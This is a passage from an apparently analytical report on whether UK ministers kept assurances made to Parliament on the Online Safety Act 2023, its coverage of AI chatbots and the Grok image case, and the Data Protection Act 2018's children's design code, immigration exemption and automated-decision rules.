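On this evidence, ministers did not break a promise by leaving the power unused, and none of the outcome labels fits. Scully said they would have discretion over whether to use it, and he gave no date and named no site that they would bring in. His remark about the "most high risk" services was closer to a commitment, but he described it as an expectation and seems to have meant it as reassurance. He went straight on to tell a Conservative colleague that the change was not about stifling innovation in areas such as distributed ledgers. Category 1 has indeed stayed small, but it is harder to say that it contains the riskiest services, because the thresholds measure only users and features.

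Campaigners still had reason to expect more. Scully had presented the change as an answer to their concern about small platforms, and had altered another clause to make it work. In September 2023 Davies-Jones, speaking for Labour, told MPs that a regime based on size was "doomed to fail", and called the amendment a significant concession. Labour won a majority at the 2024 election and its government made the regulations, but, as with the advisory council on automated vehicles, it did not do what the party had asked for in opposition.

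Parliament could have prevented this by imposing a duty, as it did on the same day for animal cruelty. Baroness Merron, a Labour peer, had won an amendment requiring ministers to review whether animal cruelty offences should join the Act's list of priority offences, which companies must tackle proactively. The government replaced her review by adding the offence of causing unnecessary suffering to the list immediately, so the change did not depend on a later minister's decision. Davies-Jones had first raised the subject in the Commons committee more than a year earlier.

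It is uncertain how much the extra duties would achieve on a site like the racist forum. Its terms of service may well allow hatred, so a duty to enforce them would change little, and its users are unlikely to want tools that filter hatred out. In the Lords committee, Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that some of these platforms have no intention of complying with any rules. The duties to remove illegal content and protect children already apply to such sites. Category 1 status would mainly have forced the forum to publish more about itself and given Ofcom more ways to penalise it.

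Ministers chose to put pressure on Ofcom instead. In a letter to the regulator after the attack on a Manchester synagogue in October 2025, the Secretary of State recalled that the government had already made small but risky services, including hate forums, a strategic priority. *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reproduces the letter. A priority is easier to change than a regulation, but it can target a particular kind of site, which a threshold based on functions cannot easily do. Ministers can still use the power in Schedule 11 to amend the regulations. If they do, section 96 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to assess services against the new thresholds and change the register.

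### A dead child's data

Two other promises from the same debate needed a second Act. One concerned families trying to find out what a child saw online before dying. The Lords committee heard that Molly Russell's family had campaigned for five years to get a partial view of the material she had seen. The coroner concluded that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". After Frankie Thomas died, the story-sharing site Wattpad refused a coroner's request, saying it was outside the UK's jurisdiction.

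Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who had sat on the joint committee, tabled amendments on this with the support of a group of bereaved parents. The government responded with its own amendments. If a coroner asks, Ofcom can now require a regulated service to provide information about a dead child's activity. Ofcom can pass this information to the coroner without the company's consent and write a report to help the inquest understand it. The largest companies must publish a policy on disclosing such data, give parents a dedicated way to contact them, reply in writing within a reasonable time, and let parents complain.

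Sajid Javid, a Conservative former cabinet minister who had worked with Kidron, told MPs on 12 September 2023 that there were still gaps. He said the Lords minister had committed the government to closing them through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. Scully was more cautious, saying that ministers "remain committed to exploring measures" to improve coroners' access and were looking for the best bill to use.

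The data bill fell with the 2024 election, but the new government included data preservation notices in its replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These notices require a company to keep a dead child's data for the inquest. This went further than Scully's promise, which was only to explore the subject. Without Javid's intervention and the parents' campaign, the government could easily have let that promise lapse with the bill.

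Parents have waited longer than coroners for the provisions on disclosure to families. In March 2026 Ofcom was still consulting on guidance about this, according to its *Online Safety Industry Bulletin* (2026). The disclosure duty also applies only to categorised services. If a child spent their last months on a small, uncategorised forum, the coroner can still seek information through Ofcom, but the parents have no right to a policy or a reply from the site.

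### Researchers' access

Outside researchers depend on what platforms choose to show them. Collins had told MPs in 2022 that companies struggled to explain even their own transparency reports. The government's amendments in the Lords gave Ofcom 18 months, instead of two years, to report on how researchers get information, and required guidance afterwards. Scully said the government would make no more changes to the bill, but would consider whether more measures were needed and whether another law, such as the data bill, could contain them, and would report back to the House. Davies-Jones called this a "loose commitment", and noted that Elon Musk had recently sought to sue the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies abuse on social media.

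By the time Ofcom published its report in July 2025, Parliament had passed the 2025 Act, which allows the government to create a new system of access for researchers "if it chooses to do so", as Ofcom puts it. Here too, Parliament has left ministers to decide whether to use a power. A year later, Ofcom was still only ready to support the work.

| Promise | Made | Became law | Took effect | Outcome |
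|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore better access to data for coroners | September 2023 | June 2025, as data preservation notices | Ofcom planned guidance on the notices for December 2025 | Kept, in a different bill |
| Make it easier for parents to deal with companies | Already in the 2023 bill | October 2023 | Late 2026, on Ofcom's timetable | Not yet due |
| Explore researchers' access and report back on whether more was needed | September 2023 | June 2025, as a power to create a system of access | No system by July 2026 | Kept in altered form |

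The dates for coroners and parents come from Ofcom's *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025). Scully gave no deadline for either promise to explore, so the delay does not count against him, but it shows that such a promise does little to commit anyone to a result.

### The duties in late 2026

The general duties on illegal content have been in force since spring 2025, and those on protecting children since that summer. Ofcom had opened investigations into nearly 100 services by its July 2026 update. In November, the chair of the Lords committee told witnesses that, according to an Ofcom report, children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's duties began. Wright suggested that regulators might be keeping pace with multiplying harms. Woods thought it was too early to judge, because enforcement had hardly started.

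The extra duties on categorised services are further behind. Littlewood and Miah (2026) noted in *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services* that companies in Categories 1 and 2A had to send Ofcom their latest risk assessments by October and publish summaries by November. A company had one month to appeal to the Upper Tribunal against its place on the register, and an appeal suspends the extra duties until the tribunal decides. All categorised services must publish their first transparency reports in 2027.

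Ofcom's consultations on most of the remaining duties closed at the end of September 2026. They covered fraudulent advertising, protection for journalism, and the identity checks and filtering tools that ministers added in March 2022 in response to the joint committee. Ofcom expects to finish its guidance on terms of service in early 2027 and the rest by the middle of that year.

The government has announced a ban on social media for under-16s, which will need new legislation. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that in October Ofcom told companies to prepare for the existing duties without waiting for that legislation.

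## Whether the Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots

When the Lords committee examined the Online Safety Bill in spring 2023, ChatGPT was about six months old, and peers asked whether the bill would cover services like it. The minister, Lord Parkinson, told them that it covered AI-generated content, except from bots that a company runs on its own service, which he thought low risk. Three years later the government was promising to close a "legal loophole" for chatbots. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and some turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

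### What the minister told peers

On 8 February 2023 a peer asked whether ChatGPT and Google's Bard fell within the bill and, if not, how the government would hold their makers responsible when children used them. In the first assurance, a written reply on 17 February, Parkinson said the bill was technology-neutral (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). He said it covered content from AI bots "where it interacts with user-generated content, such as on Twitter", and search services with AI features. He did not say how it would apply when someone simply talked to ChatGPT. The headline of Information Age's *AI chatbots to be subject to UK Online Safety Bill* left out his conditions.

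Baroness Kidron tabled Amendment 125 to settle the matter, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative, moved it for her on 25 May. It would have treated machine-generated content as user-generated in any of four cases:

- making or using it involved interacting with user-generated content
- it took the form or identity of a user
- it was illegal or harmful to children, or would be in another format
- a user had prompted it, "however minimal" the instruction

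Harding spoke mostly about child abuse images made with AI and abuse in virtual reality, which a specialist police unit had described to peers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Committee (9th Day)* (2023), she wanted the minister to explain how the bill already covered each point, in enough detail for a future court to understand. She also asked whether a service that produced such images but gave users no way to interact would be out of scope.

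Parkinson answered that the bill regulated machine-generated content unless the service provider controlled the bot. It covered an abusive bot on a social network, and anything from ChatGPT that a user posted there. It did not cover customer service chatbots because, he said, they were "low risk and regulation would therefore be disproportionate". He hoped this would reassure peers that "the intent of Amendment 125 is satisfied" (Parallel Parliament (2023)). He did not directly answer Harding's question about services without user interaction.

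Harding said she did not understand the technical difference between a customer service bot and other bots, and worried that the bill might miss other kinds in future. She withdrew the amendment, hoping for further talks. Her worry was justified, because Parkinson defended the exclusion on the grounds of low risk, but the clause excluded every bot that the provider controlled, however dangerous.

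The government did change the bill for pornography. In a factsheet of 30 June, it announced amendments to make clear that the duties on pornography providers applied to material from AI bots that the provider controls. Under section 226 of the Act, whoever offers a tool that generates content on such a service counts as controlling that content. When the Bishop of Oxford asked on 6 July whether the bill was now future-proof, Parkinson said the changes "certainly help" but that the area would need "constant examination and scrutiny" (Church in Parliament's extract from the debate).

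Later in the report stage, Baroness Finlay, a crossbencher, asked about harmful content that no user had generated. This time Parkinson gave a different reason for leaving it out. According to Parallel Parliament's *213 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay debates*, he said that providers were already liable for what they published themselves, and that the criminal law was the best way to deal with it. But criminal liability often depends on intent, and nobody at a chatbot company intends each reply. Parkinson promised to write to Finlay about what was in scope. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, had raised a similar problem in May, when he asked about bots that were out of control, and Parkinson had offered to go through worked examples with him.

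### Why the number of users matters

Apart from pornography providers and search engines, the *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates only user-to-user services. Under section 3, these are services where one user's content "may be encountered by another user". A chatbot with a single human user can qualify only if the bot also counts as a user. To count as a user under section 55, a bot must have functions that include interacting with user-generated content, and the provider must not control it, directly or through someone else. A spam bot that a stranger releases on a social network meets both conditions, but a company's own assistant does not meet the second.

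Suppose Priya uses a website to build a bot that imitates a dead singer, and the site lets other people talk to it. Other users encounter something that Priya made, so the site is a user-to-user service and must meet the Act's general duties. This is probably true even though the site's AI model writes the bot's replies, because section 55 covers content that a user generates with an automated tool.

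The Act defines a search engine as something that lets people search more than one website or database, so a chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds has the duties of a search service. Those duties would not apply to an answer it gave without searching. That is probably why Ofcom's register includes the search feature of ChatGPT and not the whole chatbot.

Suppose Ella, who is 14, talks to a companion bot in an app that does not let users share conversations. The Online Safety Act does not count the bot as a user because the company controls it. Ella is therefore the only user in her conversations, and the app is not a user-to-user service. It is not a search service either, because it cannot search the web. If the bot sent her pornographic images, the company would breach its duty to keep children from seeing pornography. But if the bot encouraged her to starve herself,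 the Act would not apply, although a social network would have to keep a post with the same words away from her.

### Ofcom's letter and the Grok images

Ofcom explained its position in November 2024, after several incidents involving chatbots. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* reports that users had also made chatbots that imitated dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

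Ofcom told companies that the Act covered services where users share a chatbot's output or make bots for one another (SCL's *This Week's Techlaw News Round-up* (2024)). The Act also covered AI tools that search more than one website or database. Ofcom urged these companies to prepare. The imitations of dead children were like Priya's bot, so the Act would apply to them, but it would still not cover Ella's app.

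The gap became a national issue after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, mainly women and children, without their consent. Grok works inside X, a user-to-user service where people share what they make with it. Ofcom and the data protection regulator both announced investigations into X, but Ofcom could not investigate xAI, according to *Non-consensual intimate images* by the law firm JMW. The difference between X and xAI matters because a person can make such an image in private and never post it, so no other user encounters it.

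*UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reported that Ofcom admitted the way the Act applies to chatbots limited what it could do about Grok. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had also questioned how far the Act covered AI. The government then promised to make all chatbot providers obey the Act's duties on illegal content. In March 2026 it formally acknowledged the gap in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a document that explains to Parliament why a bill gives ministers new powers. The memorandum states that chatbots that answer only from their underlying model, and have no way to share content, "remain unregulated".

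### Whether the assurance was wrong

Parkinson accurately told peers that the bill excluded bots controlled by the provider, and Ofcom in 2024 and the government in 2026 drew the same boundary. His defenders could add that peers in the May debate were mostly worried about abuse images, virtual reality and bots on social networks. A customer service bot was a reasonable example of a company's own chatbot when few people had used anything more capable.

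But the question he had answered in February was about ChatGPT and Bard, which their makers control, and about children using them. In the May debate, Baroness Fox opposed Amendment 125 partly because she hoped AI would give everyone a GP in their pocket and an expert tutor in every subject. A bot that gives medical advice to the public is not low risk, and peers were already discussing one before Parkinson replied. He also should not have told them that the amendment's intent was satisfied, because he had just said that the bill excluded bots controlled by the provider. The amendment's last case covered anything a user had prompted, which describes almost everything a chatbot produces.

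Parkinson was right about what the clause meant but wrong, even at the time, about how much it left out. The pornography amendments strengthen this view, since they show that within five weeks the government recognised that a provider's own AI could produce material the government wanted to regulate. None of the outcome labels fits his statement, because they apply to promises of action and he was describing what the bill already did.

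Amendment 125 would probably not have protected Ella even if peers had accepted it. It changed the definition of user-generated content, but the duties apply only to services that meet the separate definition in section 3, and her app would still have failed that definition because it had no second user. Peers would have had to change section 3 as well.

Harding's request for an answer that a court could use may even have helped the chatbot companies. Parkinson's statement that a bot controlled by the provider is out of scope was clearer than most ministerial answers in these debates, and if a judge found section 55 ambiguous, Pepper v Hart might allow a company to rely on it.

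### The powers taken in 2026

The government put its solution into the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the Lords, instead of waiting for a new bill on online safety. It tabled an amendment for report stage that added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This section lets the Secretary of State amend the Act by regulations to include generative AI services that it does not yet cover. The regulations can:

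- set thresholds or exempt some kinds of service
- impose duties similar to the existing ones on illegal content
- require companies to report child sexual abuse material
- give Ofcom powers to demand information, enforce the rules and write a code of practice
- cover services based abroad if they have links with the UK

The government argued that it could not put the detail in the bill because it had not yet consulted or gathered enough evidence. It also wanted to be able to act without waiting for another suitable bill. These are fair reasons for creating a power, but Parliament let ministers decide whether to use it and set no deadline, as it did with the power over small, risky platforms.

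Peers wanted a firmer approach and on 18 March approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend Ofcom's regime, and the final Act took that approach. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, when MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope".

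Critics objected to both the size of the power and its limits. Lawyers call a power to change an Act by regulations a Henry VIII power, and Lorna Woods told Yan that the changes proposed in this bill and another amounted to about a third of the Online Safety Act. She also called the result "a partial solution". Because an amendment has to fit the subject of its bill, and this bill was about crime, section 216A deals only with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist the most serious offences on the Act's list. Woods pointed out that chatbots also raise problems of mental health and addiction.

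Regulations under section 216A could therefore require the company to prevent its bot from producing illegal material, though they could not make it protect Ella from legal but harmful conversations, such as praise for extreme dieting.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, passed on the same day, may help her more. It gives ministers a broad power to restrict children's use of online services. This power replaced a stricter scheme from the Lords, which would have effectively barred under-16s from some services, according to DLA Piper (2026). Unlike under section 216A, ministers must lay the first regulations by a deadline, within 12 months of publishing a progress statement. If they miss it, they must explain why and lay the regulations six months later (Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*). The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots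 Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expects the government to use powers from both Acts on chatbots.

The Crime and Policing Act also deals with part of what Harding had described in 2023 by creating an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), noted that these models were "not currently illegal in the UK". In 2023 Parkinson had told peers that the law already covered possessing and distributing such images, but evidently it did not cover the tools that made them. The Act also targets AI tools that make intimate images and gives companies 48 hours to take such images down, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

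Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under section 216A by early December 2026, so the Online Safety Act still does not apply to Ella's app. Both Houses must approve any such regulations but cannot amend them. A peer who wants them to cover legal but harmful conversations will need another bill.

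## The Data Protection Act 2018

The Data Protection Act 2018 governs how organisations collect and use information about people. Baroness Kidron persuaded a minister to include one of her proposals in it, more than five years before another minister, Lord Parkinson, turned down her amendment on chatbots. The Act also contained an exemption for immigration control, which ministers repeatedly told Parliament was lawful but the Court of Appeal twice found unlawful.

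The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was due to apply in the UK and every other member state from 25 May 2018. An EU regulation takes effect without national legislation, so Parliament could not rewrite the GDPR's main rules. But it let each country decide some matters, such as the age at which children can agree to the use of their data and the grounds on which a government can restrict people's rights. The Data Protection Bill settled these matters for the UK and replaced the Data Protection Act 1998. It also set rules for the police and the intelligence agencies, whose work the GDPR does not cover. According to UK Parliament, the bill entered the Lords on 13 September 2017 and became law on 23 May 2018, two days before the GDPR applied.

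Britain was also leaving the EU, and ministers wanted personal data to keep flowing between the two afterwards. That depended on the EU accepting that British law gave enough protection, so ministers could object to almost any amendment by saying it might conflict with the GDPR. They made this objection to Kidron's proposal but accepted the proposal five weeks later, and they dismissed the same objection when critics raised it against the immigration exemption.

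### The children's design code

Under the GDPR, a company that relies on consent to use a child's data needs a parent's approval until the child is 16, but a country can lower the age to 13. The government chose 13. Kidron said this treated a 13-year-old as an adult "with nothing more than a tick of a box".

On 6 November 2017, in the debate printed in Hansard's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2017), Kidron proposed that a 13-year-old's consent should count only if the service met minimum standards of age-appropriate design. The Information Commissioner, who heads the data protection regulator (the ICO), would set the standards. They could include high privacy settings by default, hiding a child's location, and switching off features designed to keep people online. Kidron described a law firm's plain-English version of Instagram's 5,000-word terms, under which the company might keep or share a user's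 school, phone number, movements and friends.

Baroness Harding, who had run the internet provider TalkTalk, explained why companies did not do these things unprompted. She said every technology company has more ideas for its product than engineers to build them, and protecting children never gets far enough up the list. Her criticism was particularly awkward for the government because she was a Conservative who had long argued for competition over regulation.

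Lord Ashton, the minister, objected that children might move to foreign sites with lower standards, lie about their age or disguise their location. Men accused of sex with underage girls had already won acquittals by pointing out that they met on a site for adults, and he feared more such cases. He also doubted that the GDPR let a country attach conditions to the lower age. His most useful point, which came from the Commissioner, was that consent is only one of the legal grounds for using data, so a company that relied on another, such as a contract with the user, would escape the standards altogether. Kidron, who had a QC's opinion that her plan was compatible with the GDPR, withdrew the amendment so that she and Ashton could discuss it.

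On 11 December she returned with new amendments that also carried Ashton's name.

| | Kidron's amendments, November 2017 | Amendments agreed with the minister, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those relying on consent from a child or parent | All online services "likely to be accessed by children" |
| Effect of ignoring the standards | The consent is invalid, so using the data is unlawful | The Commissioner and the courts must take the code into account |
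| Parliament's role | Both Houses examine the guidance before it applies | The code takes effect unless a House objects |
| Timing | From May 2018, with a transition period | Before Parliament within 18 months of the Act |

The Commissioner's objection improved Kidron's amendment. She gave up an automatic penalty, but the amendment applied much more widely, which she said she could not have achieved without the government's help.

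The evidence that peers caused this change is very strong. The day before the November debate, a newspaper quoted Matt Hancock, the digital minister, as calling the amendment a source of "confusion and disproportionate legislation", and the government's plan relied on a voluntary code for social media companies. In December, Ashton said that Kidron "has convinced us" (Hansard, 2017). No committee questioned witnesses on the bill, but peers had evidence from an earlier inquiry into children's use of the internet by the Lords Communications Committee, of which Kidron was a member. That committee had called on the government to intervene.

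Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires the Commissioner to write the code after consulting children, parents and experts in child development. The ICO's *Standards of age appropriate design* describes the code as a set of design principles and practical privacy features, not technical standards.

Suppose a drawing app popular with ten-year-olds shares each user's location by default. The GDPR already requires the company to handle data fairly, and if the Commissioner investigates, the code counts as evidence of what fairness means for a child. Woods (2019), in *Age-appropriate design*, attributes this to section 127, which requires the Commissioner to take the code into account. Departing from the code does not in itself break the law, but the company would have to show that it had protected children in some other way. When Harding asked whether the code would have teeth,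 Ashton replied that statutory codes had "sharper teeth" than ordinary guidance because any court can consider them. Breaking the underlying law could bring a fine of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Ashton had also promised that the code would reach Parliament within 18 months of the Act, which meant by November 2019. The ICO consulted on a draft in April 2019, but the Secretary of State did not lay the final version before Parliament until 11 June 2020, according to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*. The code came into force that September, and services had a further 12 months to comply, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Age Appropriate Design Code*. Companies therefore did not have to follow it until almost four years after Ashton's promise.

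As the date approached, in July and August 2021, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all announced more protective default settings for teenagers. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the code, since the companies applied many of the changes worldwide and faced pressure from other governments too. In 2025 Parliament reinforced the code by requiring services to consider children's need for greater protection when they design how they use data. Kidron, who founded and chairs 5Rights, introduced the amendment jointly with the government, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code*.

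The same evening, Ashton refused a related request from the Earl of Clancarty for a second code, covering the data that schools collect. Clancarty wanted it because the Department for Education had passed pupils' records to the Home Office for immigration purposes. Ashton answered that the law already regulated this closely. But another part of the bill gave the Home Office new freedom to use such records without telling the people concerned.

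### The immigration exemption

Paragraph 4 of Schedule 2 to the bill allowed the Home Office to withhold a person's file to the extent that releasing it "would be likely to prejudice" effective immigration control. The exemption also limited the rights to be told how one's data is used, to have it erased and to object to its use. If the Home Office refused someone permission to stay in Britain because its records wrongly showed that they had spent a year abroad, their lawyer would normally ask for a copy of the file, find the mistake and use it in an appeal. Under the exemption, the lawyer could be denied the part of the file that contained the mistake.

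On 13 November 2017 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, moved a probing amendment on the exemption. Baroness Williams, the Home Office minister, argued that the bill already contained enough safeguards (Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017)). Officials would have to consider each request on its merits and could not use the exemption routinely. Most of the data protection principles, such as accuracy and security, would still apply. Anyone affected could complain to the Commissioner, who would have to investigate.

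Williams gave the examples of the Home Office tracking someone who had overstayed a visa and officials checking an application they suspected contained lies. Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, replied that both people seemed to have committed crimes, for which the bill had a separate exemption. Lord Lucas, a Conservative, was comfortable with the examples but said they did not match what the Home Office did, which was to collect the entire national pupil database and search it. Clement-Jones withdrew the amendment but said Williams had "a wonderful ability to create a sense of reassurance, which is quite dangerous".

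At report stage in December the government narrowed the exemption so that it no longer covered the rights to correct data and to transfer it to another organisation. Lord Kennedy said Labour was happy to support this, and his party abstained when the Liberal Democrats tried to remove the exemption. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called the concession cosmetic in a joint briefing with the3million, an organisation of EU citizens in Britain. Maria cannot correct an error in a file she is not allowed to see, and the right to transfer data does not generally apply to public bodies anyway. Williams told peers it was "not the case" that the exemption was unlawful, as the campaign group Liberty had claimed (Hansard).

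Labour had changed its mind by the time the Commons committee reached the exemption on 13 March 2018. The Home Office minister there, Victoria Atkins, said that her department saw it as a "pause", after which all rights would return (Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Second sitting)* (2018)). Liam Byrne, a former immigration minister who led for Labour, asked her three times to guarantee that a pause would never make someone miss an appeal deadline, but she did not. Darren Jones, also Labour, asked where the bill set a time limit. Atkins pointed to the words "to the extent that", meaning that the exemption would stop applying once the risk of harm had gone.

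MPs also pressed Atkins for a case that the exemption for crime did not cover. She suggested a missing parent whom the Home Office could trace through a child's school records. Louise Haigh of Labour asked whether a new provision on safeguarding children, which the committee had approved that afternoon, would cover this. Atkins replied that it "had not occurred to me". The amendment to remove the immigration exemption lost by ten votes to nine.

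The committee had already been warned in written evidence that the assurances MPs received at second reading seemed to rest on misunderstandings of the bill, Home Office practice, or both (UK Parliament's *Data Protection Bill*). The exemption also survived the Commons report stage, although Yvette Cooper, the Labour chair of the Home Affairs Committee, warned that it could endanger police data sharing with the EU after Brexit (Privacy Laws & Business' *House of Commons passes Data Protection Bill with amendments*).

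### Why the assurances failed in court

Open Rights Group and the3million lost their High Court case against the government in October 2019, but the case revealed that the Home Office had used the exemption in 60 per cent of immigration-related requests for data. The Home Office also pledged to tell people in future whenever it used the exemption, according to Open Rights Group's *"Immigration exemption" ruled unlawful under GDPR*. Until then, someone in Maria's position might not have known there was a decision to complain about, so the right to go to the Commissioner was less useful than Williams had suggested.

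The figure does not show how much information officials withheld each time. But it is hard to reconcile with ministers' assurance that they would not use the exemption routinely. If that assurance is treated as a commitment, ministers probably did not keep it.

The claimants won their appeal on 26 May 2021 on a simpler point. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a country restrict people's rights for important public purposes, but its second paragraph requires the restricting law to contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters including the scope of the restriction, safeguards against abuse, how long data may be kept, the risks to people's rights and whether people will be told about the restriction. Lord Justice Warby held that these provisions had to be in the legislative measure itself, according to a barrister's account of the judgment (Knight, 2021). The exemption contained none of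 them (Wiggin).

Williams's and Atkins's statements to Parliament could not fill this gap. They could not be used under Pepper v Hart, because the Act had no provision on these matters for them to clarify. The Home Office could have dropped the idea of a "pause" at any time without changing the law, and Maria could not have relied on it to challenge a refusal. The GDPR required protections that she could enforce.

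The court gave the government until 31 January 2022 to correct the exemption. The judges also kept it in place until then for employers and other private bodies that relied on it, to avoid sudden disruption and two different regimes (Wiggin's *Court of Appeal suspends declaration that the immigration exemption under Data Protection*). Ministers rewrote the exemption by regulations, which peers debated on the day of the deadline. A Labour peer asked how confident the government was that it would not face another challenge (Hansard's *Data Protection* (2022)). Williams, the minister who had rejected Liberty's argument in 2017, answered for the government.

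The campaigners challenged the new version of the immigration exemption and won in the High Court in 2023. The Home Office had repeated its 2018 mistake in a milder form, leaving important safeguards to a policy document that it had to write and then take into account. That document was not legislation, and ministers could change it without asking Parliament. Monckton Chambers' *Second Court of Appeal victory in immigration exemption challenge* (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on 11 December 2023.

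This time ministers had until 11 March 2024. On 31 January they laid new regulations that put the safeguards into the schedule itself, and the Lords debated them on 5 March (Hansard's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* (2024)). Nearly six years after becoming law, the Act contained the kind of protection that ministers had described in 2017 as already sufficient.

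In July 2025 the Home Office defended data protection law against calls to stop applying it to irregular migrants and foreign criminals. Lord Hanson, a Labour minister who as an MP had chaired the March 2018 committee sitting, wrote to a Conservative peer that this was unnecessary because the law already allowed the government to use data for immigration control (Hanson (2025), in *Lord Hanson to Lord Harper*).

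### Complaints for people who have not asked

The campaigners could bring their case because they were challenging the law itself. It is harder for a group to act over the misuse of particular people's data. If a charity discovers that a games company is selling the data of 100,000 children, the GDPR allows the charity to complain or sue on behalf of any child whose family authorises it. Article 80(2) lets a country allow the charity to act without this authorisation, but the UK did not take up the option.

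Williams defended the decision at second reading in October 2017, saying that the right to authorise a group was itself new and important (Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Williams of Trafford contributions to the Data Protection Act*). When ministers accepted Kidron's design code, she urged them to reconsider, since children are unlikely to know that a company has broken the code. Lord Stevenson of Labour made the same argument and noted that the Commissioner was also concerned about children and vulnerable people. Ashton replied that the bill gave people sufficient means of redress.

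Opponents of this decision eventually got a review. Section 189 of the Act required the government to examine how the existing rules were working and whether to let groups act without individuals' authority, and to report to Parliament by 25 November 2020 (Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Submits Response to DCMS Consultation on Representative Actions* (2020)). The government did not call for evidence until 27 August 2020, three months before the deadline.

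The outcome appeared early in 2021, "rather quietly" according to Mishcon de Reya's *Collective GDPR claims* (2021). The government decided not to adopt article 80(2) because it thought the existing rules already gave people, including children, strong protection and clear ways to seek redress. Officials had consulted children directly, and on 4 March Kidron asked in the Lords how the government planned to reflect their views in the law (Hansard (2021)). The government had no new legislation planned, so it could offer her little.

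The government completed the promised review late and did not change the policy. Section 189 only required ministers to look at the question again, and the department that had opposed the idea in 2017 carried out the review. A duty to respond to an independent body's recommendation would have put more pressure on ministers.

Lloyd v Google, a case highlighted in Slaughter and May's *Mass claims for data breaches*, might have given campaigners another route. One man sought compensation on behalf of millions of iPhone users who had not asked him to. The Supreme Court rejected his claim in November 2021, holding that he would have to prove the damage to each person.

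### Decisions taken by a computer alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception covers decisions that national law authorises, provided that the law protects people's rights. Clause 14 of the bill (clause 13 in the Lords) set out this protection.

Suppose the law authorises a council to let software decide benefit claims, and the software stops Sam's payments. Section 14 of the final Act requires the council to tell Sam in writing, as soon as it reasonably can, that a computer alone took the decision. Sam then has a month to ask the council to reconsider or to take the decision again with a person involved. The council normally has a month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex. Section 14 does not require it to explain why the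 software stopped the payments. Sam could ask for information about the "logic involved" under the GDPR's general rules, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether this includes the reasons for an individual decision.

Peers and MPs wanted the clause to go further. In the Lords committee, one speaker credited it with adding to the GDPR, which did not require anyone to tell people about the outcome (Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [HL] Debate* (2017)). Another, drawing on Liberty's work, argued for a ban on automated decisions that affect human rights (Hansard). At report stage Clement-Jones proposed several changes to the clause, including one to cover decisions with a significant effect on a group that shares a protected characteristic, such as race or disability (Hansard). That would have covered software whose individual decisions seem plausible but which rejects far more people from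 one ethnic group.

In the Commons committee on 13 March 2018, Byrne moved the amendment to ban automated decisions that engage human rights. Margot James, the digital minister, answered that almost any automated decision about a person engages the right to a private life, so the amendment would in practice forbid them all. She thought the right to a fresh decision was protection enough. Byrne asked how anyone could retake a decision to stop and search someone after the search had happened. James accepted that "certain things cannot be undone". Haigh said the Metropolitan Police had been trying out facial recognition at the Notting Hill carnival for three years, and James replied that it was only a trial. The amendment lost by ten votes to nine.

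James's objection to Byrne's wording was reasonable, but it did not apply to a narrower amendment from Brendan O'Hara of the Scottish National Party. He wanted the law to state that a decision counts as human only if the human input is "meaningful". Otherwise the council could have an official click "approve" on every result the software produced and argue that the decision about Sam was no longer "solely" automated. Sam would then lose the protection of section 14. James said the government was setting up a centre for artificial intelligence and data ethics, but she made no commitment on the definition, and O'Hara did not press his amendment to a vote.

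The committee changed the clause only through the government's own amendments. These gave people a month instead of 21 days to challenge a decision, and aligned the time limits with the GDPR. Byrne worried that companies might use fees to deter people from making requests. James told him that an organisation would have to prove that a request was unfounded or excessive, and that people could complain to the Commissioner.

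Parliament did not put O'Hara's test of meaningful human involvement into statute until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions that he had wanted to tighten.

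## The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on decisions made solely by computers, but Parliament argued much longer over AI and copyright, which the government had left out of the bill. Peers wanted AI companies to disclose which copyright works they had used to train their models, and defeated the government on this five times between January and June 2025. They instead got a legal requirement for ministers to publish an economic impact assessment, a report and a progress statement. Ministers published all three on time, but have not changed copyright law.

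### How copyright got into a data bill

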